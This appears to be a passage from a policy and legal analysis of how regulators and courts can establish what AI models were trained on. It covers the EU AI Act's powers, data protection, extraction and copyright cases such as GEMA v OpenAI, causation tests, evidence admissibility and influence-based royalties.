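Companies must also keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models and, as the European Commission explains, give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, which include the training method, what the model is designed to optimise for, where the data came from and how the company selected them. This is closer to what an investigator needs, because a proper description of the rewards used in training would give the AI Office a lead that it could not get by searching the training data. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, includes a standard form for this information.

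Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and further information under Article 91 of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can then require changes or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading information can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

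The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on them on 26 August. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", but a company that fails to answer one about a general-purpose model still risks a fine.

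None of these provisions mentions influence scores or requires a company to analyse its model's internals. Article 55 comes closest, because it requires companies to evaluate the most capable models with methods that reflect the state of the art. If interpretability became an established part of such evaluations, the Act could require it without being amended.

The AI Office's access to a model determines what it could examine for itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would also cover model weights, which are the bulk of a model's parameters, and the infrastructure that hosts the model. With an interface that returns only text, the Office could run behavioural tests but could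 not study features or gradients.

Article 92 does not expressly mention the training corpus. The AI Office might obtain searches of the corpus or parts of the training log under Article 91, which covers any additional information the Office needs to assess compliance. Article 91 probably would not extend to tracing a single false answer, because the Act does not require a general-purpose model to get facts such as the date of a bridge right.

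For now the AI Office relies largely on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing use and evaluation results.

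### Data governance for high-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules on data quality apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 10 requires training data that is, for the system's intended purpose, relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Companies must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

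An inspector can check most of this by examining the dataset. For example, if a hiring system will assess applicants from the whole country, the inspector can compare the people in its training data with the national workforce. Influence scores might help to find mislabelled examples, and Bae and colleagues still recommend them for this, but a mislabelled example is an error whatever its influence.

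For these systems, unlike for general-purpose models, Article 74 of the Act expressly entitles national authorities to the training, validation and testing datasets where they need them for their work. They can obtain source code only if other checks have proved insufficient. It is less clear how far the right to data extends when a company builds a hiring tool on somebody else's language model, because the company can hand over its own fine-tuning data but probably never had the pretraining corpus.

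### Personal data inside a model

Data protection law, unlike Article 10, raises the question of whether the finished model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if anyone is very unlikely to be able to extract the data from it or obtain them by asking it questions. Authorities must decide case by case, considering all the means someone could reasonably be expected to use to get the data.

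Attribution research is most useful today for this duty, though the relevant methods are extraction and membership inference, both on the Board's list of relevant tests, rather than influence functions. If a model completes somebody's telephone number, and comparable numbers it never trained on score much lower, the authority has good evidence that the model contains that number.

A failed attack is harder to interpret, because longer prompts might have succeeded. An authority assessing a claim that extraction failed should therefore ask which prompts the testers used, how many attempts they made and what access they had to the model. Under the Board's opinion, the authority should also examine how the company selected and cleaned its data, and if the documentation does not support the claim of anonymity, the company may have breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

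The law also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Deleting a page from the corpus does not change a model that has already trained on it. Even retraining without the page may not remove a person's telephone number if another page contains it. Developers can instead try to make the model unlearn the number, but many unlearning methods seem only to hide it. According to the Board's opinion, authorities can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate.

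Regulators have so far relied heavily on negotiation. In October 2026 the UK's data protection regulator announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data in training, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*. The regulator is investigating X and xAI instead. Regulators can check promises about what a company will collect more easily against its records than against the behaviour of its next model.

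People also have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but the company might meet its duty by explaining how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

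That counterfactual concerns the input to a finished system, so a regulator can test it by changing the applicant's income and rerunning the assessment, without retraining the system or looking inside it. The ruling gives the applicant no right to know which earlier customers' records led the system to rate people like her as poor risks. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the applicant's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

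### Disclosure, audits and deletion in the United States

California has required developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data since January 2026. It must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the dates when the developer first used the datasets, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works. As in the EU, the description is a summary, so the owner of the Marlow Ferry page could learn from it that a developer used a large web archive, but not that the archive contained the page. The law sets up no procedure for checking the description against the data.

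Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's records could pick an entry in a published summary and look for the data behind it, which a reader with only the summary cannot do.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further by making companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with its users' photos. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without parental permission. Both companies settled, so neither contested the remedy in court.

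These orders apply to models that a company developed using the data, and the FTC did not have to show that the data had changed what the models did. An investigator therefore needs evidence that the company used the data, and the company's own records are usually the best source. The size of the effect could matter more if the FTC sought such an order against a large language model. The developer might argue that deleting a model trained on trillions of tokens is excessive if a few thousand unlawfully obtained documents barely affected it. Low influence scores would not support that argument well, because the model might still have memorised some of those documents, and removing one document can have almost no effect when duplicates of it remain in the training data.

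### The materials behind a check

An investigator who wants to go beyond presence needs materials that no published summary contains.

| Question | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Was the page in the corpus? | The corpus, or a search index of it |
| Does the model recite the page? | The ability to prompt the model, and preferably its token probabilities |
| Did fine-tuning introduce the behaviour? | Weights from before and after, or the ability to run both versions |
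| Which pages have the highest influence scores? | Weights, the candidate pages, and enough computing power to calculate their gradients |
| How would the model answer without the page? | The corpus and its order, the training code and settings, a suitable checkpoint, and enough computing power to retrain |

A checkpoint is useful for retraining only if it includes the optimiser state, which for AdamW means two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes per number, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes and the averages another 56.

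Good records can greatly reduce the computation needed to test a page's effect. Suppose the Marlow Ferry page first appeared nine-tenths of the way through training. Training up to that point would have been the same without the page, so an investigator with a checkpoint from just before it appeared could test its removal by repeating only the last tenth rather than the whole run. Either way, the investigator would need several runs with the page and several without it.

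Developers could have all of these materials, but they may not have kept them. The AI Office can get documentation and some access to the model, and the public sees a summary and the model's answers. Annex XI of the AI Act does not require companies to keep checkpoints, optimiser states or the order of the data. According to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), the Commission recently asked for views on possible new duties, including record keeping and independent audits, but did not say which options it prefers.

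### Proving what a model was trained on

Access to a corpus is of limited use if the developer can hand over the wrong one. Cryptographic hash functions can partly solve this problem. A hash function turns any document into a short fingerprint, and finding another document with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Before training, the developer can combine the fingerprints in pairs and repeat the process on the results until one fingerprint remains. Publishing that fingerprint commits the developer to the whole corpus without revealing any of it.

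For 3.2 billion documents this takes 32 rounds. To prove later that the Marlow Ferry page was in the corpus, the developer reveals the page's fingerprint and 32 others, from which anyone can recalculate the published fingerprint. If the list is in numerical order, the developer can also prove that a page was absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries its fingerprint would have fallen between. However, this proves only that there was no exact copy, because changing even one comma changes the fingerprint completely.

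The commitment proves what was in the list, but the developer might have trained on something else. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a check called proof-of-learning. The developer keeps a log of checkpoints and batches, and a verifier repeats some stretches of training to see whether each one leads to the next checkpoint. If a share f of the stretches is false and the verifier repeats k of them at random, the chance of including at least one false stretch is approximately

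1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the log has 10,000 stretches. If 5% are false, repeating 100 gives a 99.4% chance of including at least one false stretch. But if the developer concealed only the Marlow Ferry page, and it appeared in a single stretch, the chance is 1%. Spot checks are therefore much better at detecting a large undisclosed dataset than a single document.

Repeating the right stretch of training might still not expose the page, because even a faithful repetition will not match the logged checkpoint exactly. The verifier has to allow some difference, and one page's effect could be smaller than that. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed that a dishonest developer could also exploit this allowance to build a false log that passed the check.

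Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggested another test in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model tends to predict text unusually well just after training on it, so a verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the batches the developer says came just before it. Developers could in principle use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they trained a model on the data they committed to, while keeping the data and the weights secret, but published demonstrations of such proofs have used networks much smaller than today's large language models.

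These methods need the developer's cooperation, which someone would have to require before training starts. A website owner can act without it, but only by hiding a random marker in a page before companies collect that page.

### Records, behavioural tests or internals

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that regulators and auditors should rely much more on a model's internals, because behavioural tests can miss a model that produces acceptable answers for the wrong reasons. They propose that developers build models from separable parts that auditors can inspect, and keep permanent logs linking each decision to the circuits that produced it. Certifiers could then repeat standard interventions on each new version of a model, and insurers could assess how robust its safety-critical circuits are.

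The best argument for internal analysis is that no number of ordinary prompts can rule out a backdoor, which may stay hidden until an auditor happens to try the right trigger. Internal analysis can also help when a regulator has a model's weights but not its training data, as it occasionally helped in the blind audits.

Sengupta and colleagues also claim that interpretability would help companies comply with existing law, but their examples here are less convincing. They suggest that a regulator could inspect a model's circuits to confirm that its decisions comply with anti-discrimination rules. A more direct test is to submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions. If the decisions differ, a reassuring account of the circuits would not excuse them. They also suggest that tracking the origins of a model's internal representations would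 satisfy the Act's documentation requirements. But Annex XI requires the provenance of the training data, which a company can document without interpretability research.

They acknowledge that internal analysis needs a lot of computation and expert labour, and that the necessary tools and institutions do not yet exist at scale. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which an account of a model is compelling enough to give an auditor false confidence but fails under scrutiny.

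If a regulator asked for "the most influential documents" without specifying the attribution method, the company could choose the method that gave the list it preferred, because Schoenegger and Roth found that methods disagree. Berdoz and colleagues presented their attribution method at a workshop on AI governance and describe interpretability as essential for accountable AI, but they tested the method only on small models whose complete training data they had.

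For the duties now in force, records and behavioural tests serve regulators better than mechanistic interpretability does. A corpus index can show whether an exact copy of a page was in the training data, and extraction tests can show that a model contains personal data. Regulators would benefit from securing the records first, because they can apply better interpretability methods to old weights years later but cannot recover a deleted checkpoint or a lost record of the order of the training data.

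## What courts can use as evidence

A regulator can ask for records before anything goes wrong, whereas a court decides a particular dispute, and what the claimant has to prove depends on the law under which the claim is brought. In a copyright case, it may be enough that a model contains or reproduces a protected work. In an injury case, the claimant usually also has to show that something the defendant did caused the harm, which is much harder to prove with current methods.

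### Song lyrics inside a model

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) ruled against two companies in the OpenAI group in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, brought the case. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats memorised lyrics as a copy of the work inside the model.

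Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data, so GEMA did not need membership inference. To show that the models had memorised the lyrics, its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song, then for the chorus and the verses, with no web search. ChatGPT returned altered but clearly recognisable versions. The court compared these with the originals and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

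OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show that a user could do this, it gave ChatGPT a 13-part riddle with clues such as "six times six". Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because GEMA's questions were nothing like it. A model that had never trained on the songs might solve the riddle, since the clues supply the words, but it could not recite a verse from the title alone. GEMA did tell some of the chatbots that they were experts who knew all song lyrics. That might make a model more likely to recite lyrics, but it doesn't supply any of them.

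German copyright law requires a copy to be physically fixed and perceptible, with a device if necessary. OpenAI argued that this required identifying a distinct record of the lyrics in the model. The court disagreed, comparing the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters an image's data. GEMA therefore didn't have to find the lyrics in the weights, which researchers still cannot do reliably.

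Duplicate copies of the lyrics in the training data also did not weaken GEMA's case. Duplicates make it hard to show that one particular web page affected a model, but GEMA was asserting rights in the songs themselves. The repetition probably helped GEMA, since the court noted that researchers suspect repetition is a main cause of memorisation.

The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the prompts were simple, but accepted that responsibility could pass to a user who provokes an output. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its related revenue and pay damages. The court applied German law's exception for text and data mining to copies made while preparing training data, but not to the memorised copies.

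OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. It says the ruling misunderstands how models work, and that models don't store copies of their training data that anyone can simply retrieve (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in August 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026).

### When the claimant chooses the best output

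GEMA won again in July 2026, against Suno, a US company whose program generates songs. The same court held that Suno's model had memorised six well-known works. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the ruling applies to models that reproduce works in response to relatively simple prompts.

The prompts in this case contained more of the original work than those in the OpenAI case. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, but nothing about its melody or harmony. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 4 times for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". By its own account, GEMA then chose the output that showed the infringement most strikingly.

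Choosing the best of many outputs makes a chance resemblance more likely. If each recording has a probability q of resembling the original by luck, the chance that at least one of N recordings does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N

assuming that the recordings are independent. Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so 176 prompts produce 352. If q were 1%, the chance of at least one lucky resemblance would be 97% for "Atemlos" but only 8% for "Mambo No. 5". For a long and distinctive melody, q is probably far below 1%. But lyrics influence rhythm, and a style such as "Schlager" narrows the choice of harmony, so nobody should assume that q is negligible.

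An expert could run a control test with the lyrics of similar songs released after Suno collected its training data, using the same number of prompts and choosing the closest output in the same way. If the outputs came just as close to these songs' melodies, the original result would be poor evidence of memorisation. Researchers already use this kind of control when extracting books from models.

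### The English ruling on Stable Diffusion

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London ruled on a claim by Getty Images, a photo agency, against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Munich's finding that models memorise works conflicts with the English ruling less than The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) suggests, because the two courts had different evidence before them. The article says the finding "directly contradicted" the English ruling.

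During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs. That left its claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Getty argued that copying its photographs to make the model was enough for this claim, and did not argue that the model stored them.

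The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that this model was not one, because it had never contained a copy of Getty's photographs, although training on them had changed its weights. She relied on expert evidence about how such models learn. The London court had no equivalent for the photographs of the recited lyrics in GEMA's Munich case. An English claimant who could extract whole works from a model would therefore have an argument that Getty did not make. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue in December 2025.

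Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermarks on generated images. The model must have learned the watermark from many photographs, and removing any one of them would have made no difference. The court could decide the trade mark claim from the outputs alone, without tracing the watermark to particular photographs.

The European Union's highest court may have more influence on what happens in Germany. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) points to a related case before that court, C-250/25, in which a Hungarian court has asked how copyright applies to a chatbot's training and answers.

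### Recitation and download records in the United States

American courts have mostly considered memorisation as part of fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025 on the evidence presented by the authors who sued. That evidence showed that Meta's Llama models output no more than about 50 words from any of their books, even in response to prompts designed to make the models recite the text.

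In the 2025 book study by Cooper and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of the first Harry Potter novel but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead claimant in *Kadrey v. Meta*. A court can therefore infer little about one author's books from a finding about another's, even when the model and training corpus are the same, so each claimant needs a test of their own work.

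In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week, the authors who sued did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Records of what Anthropic had downloaded were therefore more useful to the authors than any test of the model. Anthropic later agreed to settle for about $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each book covered.

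The *New York Times* used extraction in its complaint against OpenAI, attaching 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed many attempts and deceptive prompts to obtain them. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Unlike the newspaper's own prompts, these could show how often ordinary users receive such passages.

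### Proving that a document caused harm

Copyright claimants can often rely on the resemblance between a work and an output, but someone injured because of a false answer has to prove causation as well. Suppose the Marlow Ferry page also gives the bridge's weight limit as 31 tonnes when it is really 13. Route-planning software built on the model repeats the figure and sends a lorry across the bridge, which gives way and injures the driver.

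The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. A leave-one-out experiment makes a similar comparison, but it removes a training document rather than the wrongful conduct. If the developer's fault was failing to check weight limits against official records, the court needs to know what would have happened if the developer had checked them. The page might still have been in the corpus, with the check catching the error before anyone relied on it. In that case, retraining the model without the page would not show whether the check would have prevented the harm.

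Suppose instead that the fault was training on the page at all. A civil court generally asks whether causation is more likely than not, and retraining gives different results with different random seeds. Say that 80% of the models trained with the page give the wrong limit, compared with 50% of those trained without it. If the page never prevents the error, the probability that it caused the error in a model that makes it is

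(0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 37.5%

This probability is below one half, although the page clearly makes the error more common. If only 30% of the models trained without the page made the error, the probability would be 62.5%. Some courts use the same reasoning in cases about toxic substances, where evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk can show that it probably caused a claimant's illness. This reasoning is only a rough guide for a particular model, because the released model came from a single training run that may be impossible to repeat exactly.

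### When several documents would each have been enough

The but-for test fails if a second page gives the same wrong limit. If either page were removed, the model would still have learned 31 tonnes from the other, so neither would count as a cause under the test. Courts have long dealt with this problem. In the standard example, two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, treats each fire as a cause of the damage. By the same reasoning, each page would be a cause of the model's error.

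More often, many documents each contribute a little, and no single one is necessary or sufficient. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance*, a case about insurance claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. It imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The bus would have gone over without any particular one of them, but the court thought it natural to call each person's involvement a cause.

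Legal philosophers have a more exact version, known as the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Page i is a cause if the corpus contains some set of pages S for which

the pages in S are enough to produce the error, and the pages in S without i are not

Suppose that 20 pages give the wrong weight limit, and the model would learn it from any 14 of them but not from fewer. Removing one page leaves 19, so the model still learns the wrong limit. But if an expert first removes six other pages, removing that page leaves only 13, and the model's answer is corrected. The same is true of each of the 20 pages, so they all pass the test.

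An expert could run this experiment on a smaller model by removing copies until the error was about to disappear, then training models with and without the disputed page. Ordinary leave-one-out scores cannot replace the experiment, because they would be close to zero for all 20 pages.

The NESS test has the opposite weakness from the but-for test, because it can count almost anything as a cause. The model could not have given any weight limit without learning what a tonne is, and the documents it learned this from may also belong to a sufficient set. Courts therefore limit liability by also asking whether the defendant did something wrong and whether the harm was foreseeable. These limits protect the author of a dictionary but may not protect a company that knowingly sold false engineering data.

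How much the duplicates matter depends on whom the driver sues. The developer chose the whole corpus, so in a claim against the developer, the driver can ask what would have happened if it had handled all the bad pages properly. It then makes no difference that any one page was redundant. The duplicates matter much more in a claim against a single author or data supplier, who could point to all the other sources of the same error.

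A document's influence on a model is a poor measure of its author's fault. Copying *A Treatise on Bridges* into a corpus twice could increase its influence, but it would not make its author twice as blameworthy. A negligently written page may also have less effect than one containing an honest mistake.

### Claims based on a defective product

The driver may not have to identify any training data. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

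A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the driver's case, the software is defective because it directs lorries over bridges that can't bear their weight. An expert could show this by entering the same route again, or by comparing the software's weight limits with official ones for a sample of bridges. The instruction to cross links the defect to the injury, so the driver doesn't need to show why the model produced that instruction.

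Article 9 of the Directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the driver presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The driver could reasonably ask for test results, earlier complaints and the source of the software's weight limits. A request for the entire pretraining corpus would be harder to justify, because very little of it would be relevant to the claim.

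Article 10 contains several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | The product was defective |
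| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last presumption could matter a great deal for AI. The Directive's preamble mentions the difficulty of explaining an AI system's inner workings, and adds that claimants shouldn't have to explain the system's particular characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. But they still have to show that a defect or causal link is likely, so a driver who only suspects that the software was at fault would not benefit.

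A manufacturer might try to use interpretability evidence to rebut a presumption, for example by arguing that the software took the figure from the driver's own input. An attribution graph could support that argument, but rerunning the software with different input would be simpler and easier for a court to follow.

The Directive may do less for somebody who simply reads a false answer from a chatbot. Its preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper defective. A chatbot is a product because it is software, but courts have yet to settle whether a false statement is a defect in the software or only bad information. The lorry driver's claim is stronger because the software was sold to plan safe routes. The Directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury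 and damage to private property, so a historian embarrassed by the wrong opening date would have no claim under it.

### Looking at the developer's choices

Where no such strict liability applies, a claimant usually has to show that the developer was careless, so the main evidence is the developer's decisions. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong and had tried to reduce errors. The court did not need to know which training data had led to the false accusation.

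Training data can be good evidence of a developer's choices even when nobody has measured how the data affected the model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces chatbots' denials of consciousness through the training data of Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of dialogues used for fine-tuning. Šekrst points out that somebody decided to include each sentence in a fine-tuning set, whereas nobody can say why a particular sentence is in a vast collection of web pages.

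That distinction would matter in a negligence case. If the wrong weight limit came from one page among billions, the developer could plausibly say it couldn't have known. If it came from a few thousand examples that staff had selected to teach the model about bridges, a court might well expect someone to have checked them. But some developers now generate fine-tuning data automatically, so finding a sentence in that data may show only that the developer chose the process that wrote it.

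### Getting technical evidence admitted

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering the opinion to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors that can help judges assess a method, but a method can be admissible without satisfying all of them.

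The first factor is whether the method is testable and has been tested. Corpus matching does well because the other side can repeat the search and read the document. Counterfactual retraining is itself a test, provided that the expert discloses the code, the data and the number of runs. Sindlinger and colleagues describe their 2026 study as the first to check systematically, for language model pretraining, whether the examples with the highest influence scores have the relevant property. Their test assumes that particular examples teach the property, but they accept that a model may instead learn it by combining many examples, which would make an influence score harder to verify. Researchers can test a circuit by intervening on the model, but this does not test a claim about where the circuit came from.

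The second factor is the known or potential error rate. An exact search of a complete corpus is rarely wrong about whether the text is there, although it can miss a reworded copy. An extraction test has a measurable false-positive rate if the expert includes good control passages. Retraining also has one if the expert repeats each run often enough to see how much the results vary by chance.

Influence scores have no single error rate because their accuracy varies with the method, the model and the type of question. Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between methods that use different kinds of information. Even methods based on gradients can define relevance differently. One expert might list the examples with the largest scores in either direction, while another might list only those that made the answer more likely. An expert would therefore need an error rate for the exact procedure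 used in the case. Circuit analysis is further from having an error rate, since researchers seldom know the true circuit in a large model and so cannot count their mistakes.

Peer review, the third factor, probably helps all four approaches, because researchers have published work on each in peer-reviewed venues. But a court could easily give this too much weight, because review of a general method doesn't cover an expert's choices in a particular lawsuit. Anthropic also published its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on its own website. Some peer-reviewed papers criticise these methods, so a judge would have to read the papers themselves.

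The fourth factor is whether standards govern how experts use the method. Even for text matching, researchers disagree on how long a match must be. Experts using influence scores can choose their method, sample and settings, and no standard stops them from reporting only the most convenient result. For circuits, Lin and Liu propose that researchers state whether a claim is causal, explain how the experiment supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say what would change if an assumption were false. A court could ask the same of an expert's report. So far this is only a proposal, and in Lin and Liu's larger audit, two people using the same rules to judge how far papers disclosed their assumptions agreed only 57% of the time.

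General acceptance is the last factor, and in some state courts, including New York's, it is the main test for new scientific methods. Researchers widely accept that an exact match shows that a text was in the corpus, and that retraining can show the effect of removing data. They disagree about how well influence scores identify the causes of a large model's behaviour, and about how completely a circuit explains that behaviour.

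A method that passes these tests must still address the issue in the case. The driver's lawyer would want to use an influence score to show what the model would have said had it never trained on the page, but a standard score does not estimate that. A judge could reasonably exclude the score for that reason alone, even if the expert had calculated it correctly.

Evidence from small models faces a similar objection. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts for an electrician with lung cancer relied on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses of chemicals. The trial judge found too great a gap between the mouse data and the experts' conclusion about the electrician, and the Supreme Court held that judges may exclude an opinion for that reason. An expert who retrained a model with 100 million parameters to explain one with a trillion would have to show why the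 result should carry over. It would help if models of several sizes, trained on the same corpus, showed the same effect.

In the reported cases, no court appears to have admitted an influence function or a circuit analysis as evidence of where a model's behaviour came from. The Munich and London rulings did not rely on either, nor did the American rulings on Meta and Anthropic. The claimants didn't need them, because simpler evidence addressed what they had to prove.

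### Evidence that a machine produces

A model's own answer about where it learned the weight limit would be weak evidence. Šekrst, who studied chatbots' statements about consciousness, argues that a model's report about itself is evidence of what it describes only if the report refers to the model that produced it and depends on the state it describes. None of the models she studied met both conditions. Leaving out the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak changed their descriptions of themselves more than rewording the question did. She tested models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, but anyone relying on a larger model's account of its training would still have to show that the account depended on the training data.

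The lyrics in the Munich case were a different kind of evidence. GEMA presented ChatGPT's output as the alleged copy itself, not as a statement the court had to accept as true. The court only had to establish that ChatGPT had produced the output and compare it with the original.

The proposed US Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if an expert giving the same evidence would have to meet them. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The rule would probably cover a printed list of "most influential documents" and a natural language autoencoder's description of what a model was thinking.

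The federal judiciary published the draft of Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The Supreme Court must still approve any final rule, and Congress then has a period in which to block it, so it could not take effect before December 2027. Judges can already ask who ran a program and how anyone knows that it works. Rule 707 would mainly stop parties from avoiding these questions by presenting the program's output without a witness.

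German courts have no equivalent of *Daubert*. Judges evaluate all the evidence and decide whether they are convinced, which is how the Munich court reached its finding on memorisation. An influence score could therefore be easier to introduce in a German court, but the judge would still have to decide how much it proved.

### Dividing royalties by influence

Attribution scores could also determine payments to rights holders, which Sindlinger and colleagues list as a possible use. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest paying copyright owners according to their Shapley values. The Swedish collecting society STIM launched a licence for AI music in 2025 that relies on technology from Sureel to trace generated music back to the works that influenced it.

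Duplicates are a problem for any such scheme. Either of the two Marlow Ferry pages alone is enough to raise the probability of the answer 1931 by 88 points. Suppose a licence pays one euro for each percentage point of influence, and the owner of page A then publishes a second copy.

| Method of payment | Owner of A | Owner of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each page | €0 | €0 | €0 |
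| Effect of adding each page alone | €88 | €88 | €176 |
| Shapley value | €44 | €44 | €88 |
| Shapley value after A's owner adds a copy | €58.67 | €29.33 | €88 |

The first two methods pay the owners either nothing or twice what their pages contributed together. The Shapley value divides the money sensibly at first, but the copy raises one owner's share from half to two-thirds without adding anything to the model. A payment scheme can prevent this by treating all copies of a work as one, but somebody then has to decide whether a paraphrase or a cover version counts as a copy, which the attribution method cannot determine.

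The choice of method would also affect which owners get paid if, for example, a keyword method ranks the local history page highest and a gradient method ranks pages about other bridges highest. Paying for the largest scores, whether positive or negative, would even reward pages that made the answer less likely. Once money depends on the scores, owners have a reason to manipulate them, and researchers have already shown that this is possible.

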